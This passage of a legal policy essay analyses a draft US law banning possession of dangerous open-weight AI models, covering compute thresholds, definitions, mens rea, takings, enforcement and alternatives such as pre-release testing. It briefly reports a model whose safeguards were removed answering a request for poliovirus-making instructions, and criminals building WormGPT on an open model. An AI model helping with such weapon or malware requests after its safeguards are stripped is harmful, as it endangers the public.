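| Country of origin | Users of harmless models from that country | Equally dangerous models from elsewhere |

A compute threshold looks precise. Legisletter's *S. 2938* describes a 2025 bill that would regulate the deployment of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and would count an open-source release as deployment. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each active weight and each fragment of text. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights per fragment, so its main training run would cross the threshold only with about 160 trillion fragments:

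10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 160 trillion

Developers have usually reported training on tens of trillions of tokens. Later rounds of training add to the total, but one of the best open-weight models could still fall below the threshold. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) explains that developers increasingly improve models through better algorithms and designs as well as more computing power, so any fixed threshold will miss more models over time. A holder also cannot work out the training compute from the file.

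Ability is closer to what legislators worry about, but a law that relies on it alone can cover far more than they intend. For example, Sanders and Casar's bill summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, mentions only developing and deploying superintelligent systems. But the bill would also forbid people to possess any system with even one of six "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). One trait is the capacity to automate AI research, which the sponsors have said today's models can do. If they are right, someone with a capable open-weight model on a home server could be committing a crime as soon as the bill took effect.

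Their summary also extends the definition of superintelligence to systems that people "can easily" modify to reach human-level ability, but it does not define "easily". The draft instead sets a budget of $10,000 for such changes. Any figure is somewhat arbitrary, but a stated one lets two laboratories run the same test and a court check what they did.

Defining weights by purpose, as Britain does for generators of child sexual abuse images, works well for specialized models. In 1982 the US Supreme Court rejected a vagueness challenge to a similar definition, in a town's rule on items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. But this approach would miss a general-purpose model that can help make weapons, because nobody designs such a model for that purpose. Defining weights by origin is also a poor fit, since a ban on Chinese models would cover a harmless translation program but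 not a dangerous model from France. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* adds that bans on Chinese models invite retaliation and weaken the incentive to innovate.

A public list solves most of the vagueness problem, because holders can look up a model's name. There is a precedent in drug law, where the Supreme Court in 1991 upheld a statute that lets the Attorney General temporarily add a drug to the banned list without the usual lengthy procedure. Another statute covers chemicals that resemble a banned drug in both structure and effect. Similarly, the draft covers an altered copy only if it descends from a listed model and has the dangerous ability. A distilled model inherits no weights, so the department would have to list it separately.

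The list would always be late, because a model can spread worldwide in the weeks it takes to test it properly, and Mark and Scher warn that rulemaking may be too slow for AI. Testing before release would avoid the delay but raise the problem of prior restraint. A court might also treat a test of the model's answers as content-based.

### Holding, hosting and running

The four main ways of handling a weight file differ in how much harm they can do and how easily officials can detect them. Someone who hosts the file for download can publicly supply thousands of people. Businesses that hold the file and people who run the model on rented servers leave records that officials can check. A private person who only stores the file does the least harm and leaves the least evidence.

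The draft does not punish people who use a model through somebody else's website, because they never control the file. Someone who uploads the file to a rented server does possess it, because courts treat control over a thing as possession even when the thing is somewhere else.

The ban on private possession is the part most likely to fail in court, because of *Stanley*. Congress should therefore add a severability clause, which tells judges to keep the rest of a statute if they strike down one part. Congress could also make managers liable for their companies' offences, as the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* does for directors who consent to or connive at them.

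### What the holder must know

Under strict liability, prosecutors do not have to prove what the accused knew. This would be especially harsh on people who hold model weights, because a file called "model-q4-final" looks much the same whether or not the model can help design a virus. The holder could check only by asking the model for help with a weapon.

In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court heard the case of a man with a rifle that someone had altered to fire automatically. He said it had never done so for him. The Court held that the government had to prove he knew the rifle could fire automatically, because otherwise a law carrying up to ten years in prison could punish people who believed they owned an ordinary gun. Congress could remove that requirement by writing strict liability into the statute.

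If weights are speech, the Constitution might forbid punishing people who don't know what they hold. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Court struck down a Los Angeles rule that punished booksellers for stocking an obscene book even if they did not know its contents. The Court reasoned that sellers would stock only books they had inspected, and the public would lose access to lawful ones. A website with hundreds of thousands of models would likewise host only those it had inspected.

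Reason objects that the Sanders bill would punish reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness means ignoring a known risk, and anyone who follows AI news knows that a capable model might have a forbidden trait. The draft requires knowledge, which will let some guilty people go free. But this requirement will not protect everyone who avoids asking questions, because federal courts treat a person as knowing a fact if they believed it was very probably true and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it.

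Clause 4 also requires knowledge of the list. Ignorance of the law is not normally a defence, but the list could change every month, and someone who downloaded a model lawfully has no particular reason to keep checking it. Hosts could reduce this problem by notifying registered users who had downloaded a listed model.

### Researchers, defenders and automatic copies

Evaluators most need to examine the models that are dangerous enough to list. Britain's law on abuse images provides for such testing, according to the government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. The American draft relies on registration, which gives officials a say in who may study the models they have banned. They might delay approval for a researcher who had embarrassed the government, so the law should set a deadline for decisions and allow an appeal to a court.

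Security teams may not have time to register. Hugging Face needed an open-weight model within hours of an attack because closed models refused to help. Clause 5 would be better if it let a defender download a listed model during an incident and notify the department within a week. Criminals could try to abuse that exception, but they would have to identify themselves.

Computers also make copies that nobody asked for. A network may store a popular file temporarily to deliver it faster, and a backup service may keep a file for weeks after its owner deletes it. The British offence does not cover a company's automatic, temporary copies if the company leaves them unmodified and removes them promptly once it learns that the original is gone or that a court has ordered removal. In 2006, a federal appeals court in California held that a man did not possess abuse images in his browser's hidden storage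 when he did not know about the files and could not control them. The draft should apply the same rule to forgotten backups.

### People who already have the file

The Constitution bars Congress from punishing an act that was legal when a person did it, so Congress cannot punish anyone for downloading a model before the ban, but it can punish them for keeping the file afterwards. In *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925), a Georgia man had lawfully bought liquor to drink at home. The state later banned possession, and a sheriff seized his supply. The Supreme Court held that the law was not retroactive, because he could have got rid of the liquor before the ban applied to him. It also rejected his claim that the state had deprived him of property without due process.

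Holders might argue that the government must pay for the weights it makes them delete, since the Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property. The claim would probably fail. In 2020 a federal appeals court rejected a similar claim from Maryland owners of bump stocks, partly because the state had banned the devices without taking them for itself or giving them to anyone else. Deleting a file does not transfer it to the government either. A person who downloaded the weights for free would also struggle to prove a loss, although a company that had spent millions adapting the model would not.

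A law that made people hand over their copies would be easier to challenge. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the government could not make raisin growers hand over part of their crop without just compensation. The government also cannot make people report their own crimes, so the Court held in 1968 that a man could refuse to register an illegal gun. Under clause 6, people register while they may still lawfully hold the file, so registering does not admit a crime.

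### Three people under the draft

**A hobbyist** downloads a 4-bit copy of a 70-billion-weight model and keeps it on a drive. A year later the government lists the model. The copy's hash doesn't match the original's, but clause 1 covers the copy if it still has the dangerous ability. Prosecutors would have to prove that by testing that copy. The hobbyist commits no offence for the first 180 days after the listing, and is not guilty after that if they have never heard of it.

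The draft makes it a crime for the hobbyist to keep the drive after reading a notice from the website. Arguments about retroactivity and compensation would fail. An argument based on *Stanley* might succeed, since the hobbyist got the file lawfully and uses it only at home, but the court would first have to accept that weights are speech. Most likely there would be no trial, because nobody else would know about the drive.

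**A cloud host** stores encrypted files for its customers without having the keys. One file contains covered weights. The host is not guilty, because it does not know what the file contains and has no practical way to find out. Comparing hashes would not help, since encryption changes the whole file. If police identify the account and give the host good evidence of what it holds, the host must block access and should preserve the file until police get a warrant. A host that advertised itself as a safe place for banned models would be at greater risk of conviction, because a jury could infer that it deliberately avoided finding out.

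**A person who knowingly holds stolen weights** is guilty under clause 3, even if the model is harmless and the file never leaves the house. *Stanley* itself allowed bans on possessing stolen goods. Unlike present trade-secret law, the clause does not require prosecutors to prove that the holder meant to profit, so it also covers a researcher who keeps a leaked copy out of curiosity. Congress should give anyone who receives such a file unasked a few days to delete it.

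The case becomes harder if the thief posts the weights and half a million people download them, knowing from news of the theft where the file came from. In *Bunner*, the California judges refused to hold people liable under trade-secret law on the basis of such knowledge. Clause 3 does not depend on secrecy, so it would still legally apply after the leak, but the government could prosecute only a tiny fraction of the people who broke it.

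### How the police would find holders

Investigators would usually begin with a record of a download. Hosts keep logs, and people who share a file through BitTorrent reveal their IP addresses to anyone who joins the exchange. An internet provider can match an address to a subscriber.

Such a record shows that someone using the connection downloaded the file on a certain day. To search a home, police need a warrant and good reason to believe the file is still there. Someone who downloaded the file before the ban may have deleted it, as the law required, and deletion leaves no public record. Encrypted drives are another obstacle, because state supreme courts disagree about whether a suspect may refuse to reveal a password.

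More intrusive methods would find more copies. According to the *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, British border officers who reasonably suspect a traveller of carrying abuse images can require the traveller to unlock their devices, and refusing is an offence. That power does not cover models, and extending it to them would expose programmers to searches over a file that many of their colleagues use at work. Congress could instead require hosts to scan customers' storage, but courts might then treat the hosts as agents of the police and the scans as warrantless searches. Federal law on abuse images avoids this problem because it requires companies to report the images they find but not to search for them.

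Because police would find so few holders, they would have great freedom to choose whom to pursue. They might find the file while investigating a planned attack, when the offence would be most useful, or on the laptop of a protester or a critic of the government. A defendant can complain of selective prosecution, but since 1996 the Supreme Court has required evidence that prosecutors spared similar people before prosecutors must open their files. Defendants could rarely produce that evidence, since nobody knows who the other holders of the weights are.

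A ban would also have the most effect on the people who pose the least danger. Suppose 50,000 Americans hold a listed model and 20 of them want to misuse it. If 95 percent of the harmless holders delete it but only a quarter of the dangerous ones do, the ban removes about 47,500 copies but leaves 15 dangerous people with theirs. These numbers are invented, but the imbalance would be the same with any realistic ones.

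### Duties on companies

*US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) makes the best case that a ban could work without searching homes. MacCarthy would ban models that fail a safety assessment and enforce the ban through hosting sites such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon. Most users depend on one or the other, and US law applies to both.

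| Whom the law binds | What it could require | How people could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Testing before release | Foreign developers could still publish |
| Hosting sites | Removal of listed models and known copies | Foreign sites, BitTorrent, disguised copies |
| Cloud providers | Identity checks for large rentals, action on notice | Foreign providers, small models at home |
| Sellers of large servers | Records of buyers | Second-hand machines, compressed models |
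| Private holders | Deletion | Keeping quiet |

Duties on hosts and cloud providers would bind a few hundred companies at most. They have lawyers and assets in the United States, and officials can check whether they comply. When the AACS body sent its letters in 2007, users could repost the key faster than websites could delete it, but few people can host a weights file of more than a terabyte.

These duties would work best on the largest models, because some smaller ones fit on a personal device (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). Cloud providers and server sellers can do little about a dangerous model once it can run on a laptop. Stout would concentrate on companies that provide access to models, since they can see how customers use them. That is sensible for hosted models, but it would not cover models that people run at home, which no company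 monitors.

### Whether the danger justifies a ban

The case for a ban starts with the fact that nobody can recall published weights and users can remove their safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says current rules are inadequate for this. Özcan, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, writes that without much better standards each new open-weight model is "another uncontrolled experiment on the public". MacCarthy cites a test in which a Chinese model, with its safeguards removed, answered a request for instructions on making poliovirus to start a pandemic. Such an answer doesn't prove that a beginner could follow it, so clause 1 requires evidence of serious help.

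MacCarthy also rejects the argument that only criminals would keep banned models. He replies that governments ban guns and abuse images even though some people disobey. The comparison with guns is imperfect because nobody can copy a gun for free, but he is right that a ban need not stop everyone. Unskilled people gain the most from a model's help with biology, and they may also be the least able to find an underground copy and run it.

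Opponents point to lawful uses. *Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) describes a Boston hospital where an open model performed about as well as leading closed ones at suggesting diagnoses for complex cases, and could do so while protecting patients' data. It also describes WormGPT, which criminals built on an open model to write malware and phishing emails. The Atlantic Council, under the heading "Regulate conduct, not code", argues that a ban on Chinese models would hurt American start-ups and scientists. Stout adds that copies are already all over the world, and that a ban would protect a few large American companies from competition.

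These arguments are strongest against a ban on open weights in general, which MacCarthy himself calls "a terrible idea". They are weaker against a ban on a short list of models proven able to help cause a pandemic. A hospital can usually switch to another model, and a company's lost business matters less than thousands of deaths. Foreign copies remain a problem even for a short list. MacCarthy proposes cooperating with China, but until the two countries agree on which models to ban, an attacker could download a banned model abroad.

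The case for a ban also depends on the kind of danger. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* doubts that criminal hacking with open weights would become catastrophic before governments stepped in. It describes bioterrorism as scarier, though it cites the incompetence of most bioterrorists as some reassurance. A model that made them competent would weaken that reassurance. But a ban based on hacking ability would be easier to defend as content-neutral than one based on biological advice, even though the case for punishing possession is weaker for hacking.

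Testing models before release would prevent more harm than punishing people for holding them afterwards. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes that American developers regularly publish capable models once the models pass independent risk evaluations. In return, developers would be protected from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. *Beyond the Binary* also proposes making openness depend on a rigorous risk assessment, and neither proposal requires police to search people's homes for files.

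Congress could get most of the draft's benefit by keeping clause 3 on stolen weights and the duties on businesses and hosts, but replacing the ban on private possession with an offence of holding covered weights in order to commit a serious crime. That offence would let police act on evidence of a plan before an attack, without criminalising hobbyists. A full ban on private possession would be easiest to justify in the first days after a model proven able to help start a pandemic was stolen or released by mistake, when few people had copies and investigators could still hope to find them all.
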